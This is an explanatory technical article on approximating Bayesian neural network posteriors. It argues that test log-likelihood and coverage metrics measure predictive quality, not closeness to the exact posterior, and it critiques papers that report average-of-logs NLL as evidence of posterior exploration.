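# Why high test log-likelihood can mislead about Bayesian neural network posteriors

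## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what does it mean to approximate its posterior?

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network in which every weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Its appeal is that its predictions come with an estimate of how far to trust them. David MacKay and Radford Neal did much of the founding work in the first half of the 1990s. The distribution over the weights, called the posterior, follows from Bayes' rule, but nobody can compute it exactly for a network of practical size. Researchers therefore approximate it, and they commonly judge the approximation by how well it predicts data not used in the fitting. A high score shows that the predictions are close to the data, but the approximation can still be far from the posterior, even in very small models.

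### From weights to predictions

An ordinary neural network is a function $f(x; w)$ that turns an input $x$, such as an image or a row of measurements, into an output. The symbol $w$ stands for a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. In the plainest design, as Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, sets it out, the function alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed nonlinear function $\psi$ to each resulting number. With one intermediate ("hidden") layer this gives

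$$f(x; w) = \psi(x W_1)\, W_2,$$

where the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ together make up $w$. A common choice for $\psi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.

The function becomes a statistical model once one adds an account of how observations scatter around its output. For a numerical target the usual assumption is $y = f(x; w) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For classification the output is a set of class probabilities. In both cases each setting of the weights assigns a probability (or density) to the whole training set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ input-output pairs. As a function of the weights, this is the likelihood:

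$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, w).$$

Standard training looks for the one $w$ that makes the likelihood as large as possible. A Bayesian analysis begins instead with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights stated before any data arrive. Very often it is an independent Gaussian with mean zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

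$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

This is the exact posterior. "Exact" means only that the distribution follows from the stated prior, likelihood and training set, whether or not the prior and likelihood are realistic.

To forecast a new observation $y^*$ at an input $x^*$, one averages the forecasts of all possible networks, each with the weight that the posterior gives it:

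$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, w^{(s)}).$$

The result is the predictive distribution. In practice, people approximate it with the sum on the right, using $S$ weight settings drawn from the posterior or from a substitute for it. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes the integral as an ensemble of uncountably many networks.

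Maximising $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)$ gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) weights. With a Gaussian prior, this amounts to ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Although MAP uses a prior, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that it is not Bayesian inference, because its predictions still rest on a single setting of the weights.

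### Noise in the observations and uncertainty about the weights

The predictive distribution mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Even someone who knew the right weights could not foresee the noise $\varepsilon$; the literature calls this aleatoric uncertainty. Ignorance of the weights themselves is epistemic uncertainty, and the posterior describes it. For a numerical target with constant noise the two simply add up:

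$$\mathrm{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{w \sim p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[f(x^*; w)\big].$$

More training data generally shrinks the last term but does not change $\sigma^2$. The last term also varies with the input, because networks that agree near the training points may disagree widely elsewhere.

When $\sigma$ is fixed, approximating the posterior can change the width of the forecast only through the last term. That is why Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, gave every method the true noise level. When a model estimates the noise along with the weights, an error in the noise may compensate for an error in the weight uncertainty, so a forecast of sensible total width is weaker evidence about the posterior.

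### Why exact computation fails

Multiplying the likelihood by the prior is easy for any given $w$, since it takes one pass over the training data. The normalising constant $p(\mathcal{D})$ is hard to compute because it is an integral over every possible setting of all the weights. Yao and colleagues' regression network is tiny by modern standards, with one input, one output and 50 hidden units, but it has about 150 weights. Trying just ten values for each would take some $10^{150}$ evaluations. The integral has a closed form for linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, but not for a network with the nonlinear function $\psi$.

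The shape of the posterior adds to the difficulty. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 50 units therefore has $50!$, or about $3 \times 10^{64}$, equivalent orderings, and under the usual priors the posterior has a matching peak for each. Ober notes that ReLU networks have a further symmetry, since multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor doesn't change the output.

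### The approximations in use

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the reference method. It simulates a particle sliding over a surface whose shape comes from the posterior density, records the particle's position after each run, and applies an accept-or-reject test, called the Metropolis-Hastings correction, to remove the simulation's error. HMC needs only the product of likelihood and prior, not the intractable constant that normalizes it. As the simulation runs longer, the distribution of its samples converges to the exact posterior. However, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

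Stochastic-gradient samplers reduce this computation by using only a small random batch of the data for each move. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to ordinary gradient steps, and stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC) also gives the weights momentum. Most versions omit the accept-or-reject test, and the random batches distort the distribution they sample from. They are guaranteed to reach the exact posterior only as the step size, which controls how far the weights move in one update, shrinks towards zero.

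Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. One picks a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and searches for the member with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The search is possible without knowledge of $p(\mathcal{D})$ because of the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) = \log p(\mathcal{D}) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big).$$

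We can estimate every term on the left. Since $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ does not depend on $q$, raising the left side must reduce the divergence on the right. Blundell and colleagues' Bayes by Backprop gives each weight an independent Gaussian and learns the means and standard deviations by gradient descent. This only doubles the number of parameters, but independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between weights.

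Probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) also produces one Gaussian per weight. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, send means and variances forward through the layers, replacing the distribution at each layer with Gaussians that have the same means and variances. They then use gradients of the log probability of the observed target to update the mean and variance of every weight.

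The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the MAP weights, wide in directions where the log posterior is flat and narrow where it curves sharply. It describes the posterior only near that one peak, so it misses heavy tails and other peaks.

In SWAG (short for SWA-Gaussian), Maddox and colleagues take a trained network and continue stochastic gradient descent at a high constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving instead of settling. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the weights visited, so its width depends on the learning rate, which the user has to choose.

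Monte Carlo dropout is a small change to ordinary dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) leave dropout on at prediction time and average over repeated passes. They derive the procedure as variational inference in a related model, the deep Gaussian process. Ober reports that later work objected that the distribution implied by dropout has an infinite KL divergence from the true posterior and does not concentrate as data accumulate.

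A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles for uncertainty estimation in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), as a non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian neural networks. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging, but under a prior that is learned from the data and puts all its mass on a few points. This gives ensembles a Bayesian interpretation, but it doesn't bring them any closer to the posterior for a prior chosen before seeing the data.

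Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling now takes roughly as much computation as the initial optimisation, and they collect results in which samplers match or beat ensembles and other optimised baselines on most measures. The largest case is the fine-tuning of 218 million of a language model's 8 billion weights. The measures, which include log predictive density, accuracy and calibration, assess predictions. The results therefore support using sampling for prediction, but they do not show how close the samples are to the exact posterior.

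### Three distributions to keep apart

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, trace much of the confusion to three distributions over a new observation. The data-generating process is the real-world process that produces $y^*$ at the input $x^*$. The exact predictive distribution averages the network's predictions over the exact posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$. The approximate predictive distribution averages them over $q(w)$ instead.

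A score computed on held-out data, such as test log-likelihood, estimates how close the approximate predictive distribution is to the data-generating process, because that process produced the data. Posterior fidelity is how close the approximation is to the exact posterior, or how close its predictive distribution is to the exact one. The score could serve as a proxy for fidelity if the exact predictive distribution and the data-generating process were nearly the same, but there are two common reasons why they differ.

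One reason is misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's weights reproduces the process that generated the data. Deshpande and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to observations that follow a curve. A large network can fit most curves, but it is still misspecified if it assumes noise of constant size and the real noise grows with the input. The other reason is a shortage of data. Even in a well-specified model, a small training set leaves many settings of the weights plausible, and the average over all of them can differ a good deal from the true process.

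An approximation can match the posterior over weights or the posterior's forecasts, and the symmetries described above show how much these two kinds of fidelity can differ. Suppose an approximation captures one of the $50!$ equivalent peaks perfectly and ignores the rest. If the peaks are well separated, its forecasts match the exact posterior's, yet its KL divergence from the posterior over weights is $\log 50!$, or about 148. A perfect match in the weights guarantees a perfect match in the forecasts, but as Ober stresses, when the match is imperfect, a smaller divergence in the weights does not necessarily mean closer agreement in the forecasts.

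### Overconfident is not the same as too narrow

A forecast can have too little uncertainty in two senses. It is overconfident if its stated uncertainty is too small for the errors it actually makes. It is too narrow if it has less uncertainty than the exact posterior would give, regardless of how large its errors are.

An approximation can be much narrower than the exact posterior without being overconfident, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the model uses the correct value. At an input far from the training data, the network's output has standard deviation 1.2 under the exact posterior, so the exact forecast has standard deviation $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.2^2} = 1.3$. Under an approximation centred on the same value, the output has standard deviation only 0.375, so the forecast has standard deviation $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.375^2} = 0.625$. If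 the errors there have a typical size of 0.6, the approximate forecast is not overconfident, even though it is less than half as wide as the exact one.

Now suppose the real noise has standard deviation 1 while the model still assumes 0.5, and there is enough training data that the exact posterior spreads the output by only 0.1. The exact forecast then has standard deviation 0.51, while its errors are about 1, so it is badly overconfident. Even so, the exact posterior can't be too narrow as an approximation, because it is the standard against which approximations are judged. An approximation with a spread of 0.375 would again give a forecast standard deviation of 0.625. This forecast is wider than the exact one, so it departs from the posterior, but it matches the errors better.

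The experiment by Yao and colleagues includes a case of the former kind. They generated data from a smooth cubic curve with no training inputs between −1 and 1. In that gap the HMC forecast widens, while the PBP forecast has the same mean but far less uncertainty. The curve happens to lie close to that mean, so PBP's narrow band fits the held-out points well and gets a higher test log-likelihood than HMC. PBP has lost most of the uncertainty that the stated prior and likelihood imply, but this cannot be seen from the score.

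### Training, validation and test data

Comparisons of this kind divide the data into separate sets. The training set enters the likelihood and determines the posterior. Researchers use the validation set to make choices that the fitting procedure leaves open, such as the step size, when to stop training, or which of several runs to keep. They use the test set only for the final score, because a score on data that had influenced any of those choices would tend to overstate performance.

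The cubic example used 80 training points, 20 validation points and 200 test points. The training and validation inputs lay on either side of the gap and the test inputs ran across it, so the test set included a region where the other two had no points. Yao and colleagues ran each method from 20 random starting points and kept the run with the highest validation log-likelihood. They found that choosing by the variational objective instead gave indistinguishable results, so the selection rule probably did little harm in their case. Still, selecting on validation data has no counterpart in Bayes' rule, because the exact posterior depends only on the prior, the likelihood and the training set. Such selection favours whichever approximation best predicts the validation points.

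## What does test log-likelihood measure?

Test log-likelihood measures how much probability a forecast gave to held-out observations. To compute it for an approximate posterior $q(w)$, one looks up the density $p_q(y \mid x)$ that its predictive distribution gives to each of the $N^*$ test observations, takes logarithms and averages them:

$$\mathrm{TLL}(q) = \frac{1}{N^*}\sum_{n=1}^{N^*} \log p_q(y_n^* \mid x_n^*).$$

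A higher test log-likelihood is better, but many papers report its negative, NLL, for which lower is better. In classification, the score is the log of the probability given to the correct class, so it never exceeds zero. In regression, it can be positive, because a density can exceed 1, and it depends on the units. Recording lengths in centimetres instead of metres lowers every score by $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Differences between methods on the same data do not depend on the units. A difference of 0.1 means the better method gave the observations densities about 10% higher on geometric average.

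The score responds both to the size of the errors and to the uncertainty that the forecast states. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the log density at $y$ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The first term favours a small $s$, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to $s$. If the forecast uses the same $s$ at every point, the best choice is the root mean square error (RMSE). Doubling $s$ from there lowers the score by 0.32 per point and halving it lowers the score by 0.81, so overconfidence is penalised more than excess caution by the same factor. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober et al., 2021) describes a built-in trade-off in this score between the fit of the mean and the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

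### The divergence behind the score

A test set is a sample, and the average over it estimates the average over everything the data-generating process could produce. Statisticians call this quantity the expected log predictive density, or elpd. Write $p_*(y \mid x)$ for the density of the real process. Then

$$\mathrm{elpd}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim p_*}\big[\log p_q(y \mid x)\big].$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p_*(y \mid x)$ inside the expectation gives the identity on which Deshpande and colleagues base their case for the score, written here for forecasts that depend on an input:

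$$\mathrm{elpd}(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_*(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{does not depend on } q} - \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Ranking methods by elpd is therefore the same as ranking them by their KL divergence from the data-generating process. Neither the prior nor the exact posterior appears in the identity. Like any other forecast, the exact posterior's forecast scores high only to the extent that it resembles the data-generating process.

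The constant is the score that the true process would get if used as the forecast, and no forecast can score higher on average. This maximum is about 0.88 for Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and about −1.42 with standard deviation 1. Nobody knows the constant outside simulations, so we cannot tell from a single test log-likelihood how far a forecast is from the truth, and only differences between methods are informative.

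### How precise is the estimate?

If the test points are independent draws from the process, the law of large numbers guarantees that the test average converges to elpd as the test set grows. This holds even for a badly misspecified model, because the argument puts no condition on the forecast except that its elpd is finite. For a finite test set, the standard error is $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{N^*}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the individual log densities. An approximate 95% interval for elpd is then

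$$\mathrm{TLL}(q) \pm \frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{N^*}}.$$

If the individual log densities have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is 0.02 with 10,000 test points, 0.09 with 500, and 0.14 with 200, the number Yao and colleagues use in their cubic example. Many published differences between inference methods are about that size.

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that one method has the higher elpd only if the two intervals do not overlap. This rule is cautious because the methods are usually scored on the same test points, and a point that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so the difference between their scores varies less than the separate intervals suggest. Computing the difference at each point, and then the standard error of those differences, gives a more sensitive test. Both approaches account only for variation from the sampling of test points, not for the variation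 that a new training set or a new random starting point for the optimiser would add.

### Why the logarithm?

Scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened, instead of the logarithm of that probability, would encourage exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Forecasting 70% gives an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, while forecasting certain rain gives 0.7. With the logarithmic score, forecasting a probability $r$ gives an expected score of $0.7\log r + 0.3\log(1-r)$, which is highest at the honest forecast, $r = 0.7$.

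Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no forecast can expect a higher score than the distribution that actually generates the observations. Let $S(P, Q)$ be the expected score of forecast $Q$ when observations come from $P$. *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (2026) gives the definition for losses; turned round for a score where higher is better, it reads

$$S(P, P) \ge S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q.$$

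The rule is strictly proper if equality holds only when $Q = P$. The logarithmic score is strictly proper because the gap between the two sides is $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, which is never negative and is zero only when $Q = P$.

Many rules are strictly proper, but the logarithmic score is also local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the observed value. *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process* (2026) gives the standard result that, under mild regularity conditions, no other rule is both strictly proper and local. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits a version of this result, for differentiable rules, to a 1979 paper by José Bernardo. The uniqueness holds up to rescaling and only under this narrow definition of "local". If a rule may also use derivatives of the density at the observed value, other proper rules exist, and some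 of them do not need the density's normalising constant.

Test log-likelihood also has a practical advantage. Minimising the logarithmic loss on training data is maximum likelihood estimation, so networks are usually trained and tested with the same score. Test log-likelihood is a reasonable default for someone who wants good probabilistic forecasts and has no particular decision in mind.

Because the score is local, though, it ignores how close the rest of a forecast's probability is to the outcome. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees. One forecast put most of its probability near 21 degrees and another near 40, but both gave density 0.01 at 20. They receive the same score, although the first was nearly right. Other strictly proper rules, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), take this distance into account.

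### Disagreements with other measures of prediction

Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score. It does not determine the ranking of imperfect forecasts, which can differ between measures. RMSE, for example, depends only on each forecast's mean.

Deshpande and colleagues built a small regression in which test log-likelihood and RMSE favor different models. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 25, and each target equals its input plus noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. One model is a line through the origin with Gaussian noise, so only its noise distribution is wrong. The other has the correct Laplace noise, but its intercept is fixed at 0.45 instead of 0. They fit each model's slope and noise scale by maximum likelihood on 100,000 observations. On 395,000 test points, the Laplace model has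 the higher test log-likelihood, −1.389 against −1.420, with a standard error of 0.002. But the Gaussian model makes better point forecasts, with an RMSE of 1.000 against 1.025.

Because the data-generating process is known here, we can calculate the best possible score. Laplace noise of this scale has an entropy of $1 + \log\sqrt{2} \approx 1.347$, so that score is −1.347. The Laplace model scores about 0.04 lower and the Gaussian model about 0.07 lower. The wrong noise shape adds more KL divergence than the slightly misplaced line does, while RMSE reflects only the misplaced line.

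Their other example has a much larger error in the mean. They fit two Gaussian processes (models that place a distribution on functions) to 100 noisy observations of $\sin(2x)$, with noise variance 0.1. One has a periodic kernel, which suits the curve, but they fixed its noise variance at 1.6, sixteen times the true value. The other has a squared-exponential kernel and a freely fitted noise level. It treats the oscillation as noise and predicts a value near zero everywhere. The periodic model has the lower RMSE (0.355 versus 0.737), but the squared-exponential model has the higher test log-likelihood.

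The Gaussian formula above explains how this can happen. A forecast with an RMSE of 0.355 and a variance of 1.6 scores about −1.19, even before adding any uncertainty about the curve. A forecast with an RMSE of 0.737 and a standard deviation of the same size scores about −1.11. The flat model's predictions are less accurate, but its standard deviation matches the size of its errors. Nobody would choose a noise variance of 1.6 for these data, so the example shows that the measures can conflict, but not how often they do in practice. The regression is more troubling in that respect, because the measures conflict even with ordinary models and a huge training set.

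A small KL divergence does not guarantee that the means are close. Suppose a model matches the true distribution $P$, except that 1% of the probability at every point is moved a distance of 10,000 in the same direction. The new density is at least 0.99 times the old one everywhere, so the divergence from $P$ is at most $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, but the mean moves by 100. Deshpande and colleagues cite a general result of this kind for means and variances, and recommend choosing a scoring rule that targets the quantity of interest, such as squared error for a mean.

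Rounded data allow a continuous forecast to reach an arbitrarily high test log-likelihood. If a target takes only whole-number values, the forecast can put a little probability into extremely narrow spikes at those values. Narrowing the spikes raises the density there, and therefore the score, without limit, even though the spikes reflect only the fact that the data are rounded. The KL identity above does not cover this case because it assumes that the process has a density, and rounded data have none.

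### Averaging before or after the logarithm

A Bayesian neural network leaves room for another ambiguity, because its forecast is an average over many settings of the weights. Test log-likelihood averages the densities first and takes the logarithm afterwards. Some papers instead take the logarithm for each setting of the weights and then average the logarithms:

$$A(q) = \int \ell(w)\, q(w)\, dw, \qquad \ell(w) = \frac{1}{N^*}\sum_{n=1}^{N^*} \log p(y_n^* \mid x_n^*, w).$$

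*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (Dusenberry et al., 2020) gives both formulas in negative form. It calls the negative log of the average the mixture NLL, and the negative average of the logs the average NLL or Gibbs cross-entropy. Papers often call either one just "NLL".

The two can differ a great deal. Suppose an approximate posterior consists of two equally weighted samples, A and B, and there are two test points:

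| Forecast | Density at point 1 | Density at point 2 | Mean log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.20 |
| Sample B alone | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.20 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The log of the average is −0.69 per point, while the average of the logs is −1.20, the same as either network's score alone. Each network is badly wrong at one point where the other predicts well, so averaging their forecasts improves the score, but averaging their log scores does not. $A(q)$ is the expected score of someone who picks one network at random from $q$ and uses it for every prediction. Because the logarithm is concave, $A(q)$ can never exceed the log of the average.

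The average of the logs also behaves differently as a target for optimisation, because it is linear in the weight distribution. For any two distributions $q_1$ and $q_2$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$A\big(\lambda q_1 + (1-\lambda) q_2\big) = \lambda A(q_1) + (1-\lambda) A(q_2).$$

Let $\hat w$ be the weights with the highest individual test score, so that $\ell(w) \le \ell(\hat w)$ for every $w$. Averaging both sides over $q$ gives

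$$A(q) \le \ell(\hat w),$$

with equality if $q$ puts all its mass on $\hat w$. A point mass on the best weights is therefore optimal, and no distribution with real spread can do better. If several settings tie for best, any mixture of them does equally well, but never better. In a well-specified model with an unlimited test set, the best weights are the true ones, so the ideal "posterior" by this measure has no uncertainty about the weights at all.

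The average of the logs is therefore not a scoring rule for forecasts, because it can give the same forecast different scores. A single network that gives density 0.5 at both test points in the table would make the same forecast there as the average of A and B, so both would have a test log-likelihood of −0.69. But the average of the logs would be −0.69 for the single network and −1.20 for the pair.

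For regression with fixed Gaussian noise, one can write down the cost of the spread. Let the network's output at some input have mean $m$ and variance $v$ under $q$. The average of the logs there is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y-m)^2 + v}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The variance $v$ lowers the average of the log, however large the errors are. But in the log of the average, $v$ widens the forecast, which raises the score when the errors are larger than the noise alone would explain.

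The average of the logs has a proper use in training, as the data-fit term of the variational objective. That objective also includes a KL penalty for departing from the prior, which stops $q$ from collapsing onto a single point. Fortuin and colleagues write the objective with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the penalty, and the standard method sets $\lambda = 1$. A test score made of the data-fit term alone has no such penalty.

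With one sample, the two formulas give the same value. As the number of independent samples grows, the estimated log of the average rises in expectation towards its true value, while the expected average of the logs stays the same. A method that averages 500 networks therefore has a higher expected test log-likelihood than the same method with five, even if both draw from the same distribution.

### Recent papers that report the average of the logs

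Researchers who develop general-purpose samplers often test them on a Bayesian neural network. In *Diffusive Gibbs Sampling*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced one that later papers have reused. It has 20 inputs, 25 hidden units and 550 weights. They drew true weights from the prior and used them to generate 500 training points and 500 test points, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. With the same number of posterior density evaluations for each method, their sampler reached an average test NLL of 0.189, against 0.315 for HMC and 0.548 for a single MAP network. They speculated that their sampler did better because it covered a broader range of the posterior's peaks.

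Cherradi, Janati El Idrissi and colleagues (2026) use this set-up with a new sampler in *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo*. They define NLL as the negative mean log density over the test set for each sampled network, averaged over the networks. This equals $-A(q)$, the negative of the average of the logs. Their sampler gets 0.129, compared with 0.202 for Diffusive Gibbs Sampling and 0.222 for a standard Langevin sampler. They read the lowest value as a sign of "improved posterior exploration and predictive performance".

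The formula does not support the inference about exploration. Because it averages the log-likelihoods of individual networks, finding another peak of the posterior cannot improve the score unless the networks at that peak individually predict better than those already found. The difference of 0.072 between the two best samplers could come entirely from a smaller spread in the networks' outputs. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an output variance of $v$ lowers the score by $v/0.02$, so reducing the outputs' standard deviation from, for example, 0.100 to about 0.0925, with the same mean forecast, would account for the whole difference. More accurate mean forecasts could also account for it, and we cannot tell from the score which explanation is right. A smaller spread would bring the samples closer to the exact posterior only if they had been too spread out before.

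In *Conditional Diffusion Sampling*, Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2026) say they used test NLL because they had no reference samples from the posterior of their 550-weight network. For the other distributions among the eight they tested, they could compare samples with reference samples from the target, using measures such as the Wasserstein distance. For the network, they computed the test NLL of each sampled network and averaged the results, which is again the average of the logs. Their method did best, and they took this to demonstrate a superior ability to explore complex posteriors with many peaks. The lack of reference samples explains why they needed a substitute, but the average test NLL measures how well single networks predict, not how well a sampler explores the posterior.

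If one sampler's networks have a much lower test log-likelihood than another's, that sampler may well be stuck in a region of low posterior probability. A high test log-likelihood is much weaker evidence that a sampler approximates the posterior well, because a distribution that has collapsed onto a few accurate networks can also score highly.

Taking the log of the averaged forecast removes the built-in penalty on spread, but the score still measures prediction. Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, defines NLL this way and applies it to image classifiers with about 43 million and 305 million weights. On a set of pet photographs, the smaller network gets an NLL of 0.299 with Kim's method and 0.310 with standard variational inference. Kim takes lower NLL, together with better calibration, as a sign of "better convergence".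 Lower NLL is evidence of better forecasts for these photographs, but showing convergence to the posterior would require a comparison with the posterior itself.

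## How are coverage and calibration measured, and how reliable are the measurements?

Many papers on Bayesian neural networks supplement test log-likelihood with a check on the stated uncertainty, such as how often prediction intervals contain the observations or how well class probabilities match observed frequencies. Like test log-likelihood, these checks compare forecasts with data, not with the exact posterior, and they are harder to estimate well than they look.

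### Coverage and width of prediction intervals

For a 95% prediction interval, one takes the points $l_n$ and $u_n$ that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the predictive distribution at test input $x_n^*$. The prediction interval coverage probability (PICP) is the share of test observations inside their intervals, and the mean prediction interval width (MPIW) is the average length:

$$\mathrm{PICP} = \frac{1}{N^*}\sum_{n=1}^{N^*} \mathbf{1}\{l_n \le y_n^* \le u_n\}, \qquad \mathrm{MPIW} = \frac{1}{N^*}\sum_{n=1}^{N^*} (u_n - l_n).$$

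A PICP well below 0.95 means the forecasts are overconfident, and one well above 0.95 means the intervals are wider than the errors require. Yao and colleagues describe the usual aim as a PICP close to 95% with the smallest possible MPIW. Coverage alone is too easy to achieve, because a model that ignores the inputs can get a PICP of about 0.95 by always giving the interval that holds the middle 95% of all targets.

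PICP can also fail to distinguish very different forecasts. In the cubic example, all eleven methods, including HMC, had a PICP of 1.00, although the MPIW ranged from 2.01 for PBP to 3.71 for SGHMC, with HMC at 3.09. This is probably because the test targets contained no noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 requires a 95% interval 1.96 wide, so PBP should have missed about one noisy observation in twenty. PBP's RMSE was also only 0.12, which it could not have reached on targets with that much noise. Intervals wide enough for noisy observations easily contain a noise-free curve, whichever method produced them.

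With independent test observations, PICP has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N^*}$, where $p$ is the true coverage. For 95% coverage and 200 test points this is 0.015, so a PICP anywhere between 0.92 and 0.98 is compatible with correct intervals. A forecast of the wrong shape can have the right coverage at 95% but the wrong coverage at 50%. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025), which tests a sampler for Bayesian neural networks, therefore compares coverage at the 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% levels. Deep ensembles were underconfident on a bike-sharing dataset and overconfident on a protein dataset, while the sampling methods were generally better calibrated. The estimates at the highest levels are less reliable on smaller datasets because very few test points fall in the tails.

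### Marginal and conditional coverage

PICP describes the intervals from one training set, averaged over all test inputs. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, set it beside two other coverage probabilities. Write $C_{\mathcal{D}}(x)$ for the interval that a method produces at input $x$ after training on $\mathcal{D}$. The three quantities are

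$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PICP:} &\quad \Pr\big(Y^* \in C_{\mathcal{D}}(X^*) \mid \mathcal{D}\big), \\
\text{marginal coverage:} &\quad \Pr\big(Y^* \in C_{\mathcal{D}}(X^*)\big), \\
\text{conditional coverage:} &\quad \Pr\big(Y^* \in C_{\mathcal{D}}(x) \mid X^* = x\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Marginal coverage averages over training sets and test points. Conditional coverage averages over training sets and noise at a fixed input. Staber and Da Veiga could estimate both of these, along with the PICP, because they generated 500 training sets for each of their synthetic problems. The PICP of SGLD came close to the target on some of those training sets, but its marginal coverage fell well short. A researcher with real data has only one training set, so they suggest resampling it with methods such as the bootstrap.

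Good average coverage can hide bad coverage at every single input. Suppose that a method's 95% intervals contain every observation at 90% of the inputs, but only half of the observations at the other 10%. The average is

$$0.9 \times 1.00 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.95,$$

which is exactly the stated level. If the errors are Gaussian and the intervals are centred correctly, coverage of 0.50 means that an interval has about a third of the width it needs. Coverage that rounds to 1.00 means that it is at least 1.4 times as wide as it should be. The forecast is therefore too cautious at most inputs and badly overconfident at the rest.

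An approximate posterior could easily produce this pattern. The 10% might be inputs far from the training data, where the approximation has lost most of the weight uncertainty, while an inflated noise estimate widens the intervals everywhere else. A test set of 200 points would have about 20 in that region, and about 10 of them would fall outside their intervals. Someone who knew which region to check could notice these misses, but the region can be hard to find when there are many input variables.

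### Coverage of the exact posterior

Poor coverage would be evidence against an inference method if the exact posterior's intervals were sure to have the stated coverage. They do have it, but only on average over functions drawn from the prior. To see why, draw weights from the prior, use them to generate a training set, and then use the same weights to generate a new observation $y^*$ at $x^*$. Given the training set, $y^*$ follows the exact predictive distribution, so the exact 95% interval contains it with probability 0.95. Averaging over training sets gives

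$$\Pr\big(y^* \in C_{\mathcal{D}}(x^*)\big) = \int \Pr\big(y^* \in C_{\mathcal{D}}(x^*) \mid \mathcal{D}\big)\, p(\mathcal{D})\, d\mathcal{D} = 0.95.$$

Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, prove the same result for intervals around a parameter if the likelihood is correct. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also distinguishes coverage averaged over the prior from coverage at one fixed parameter, and Bayesian intervals do not guarantee the second kind.

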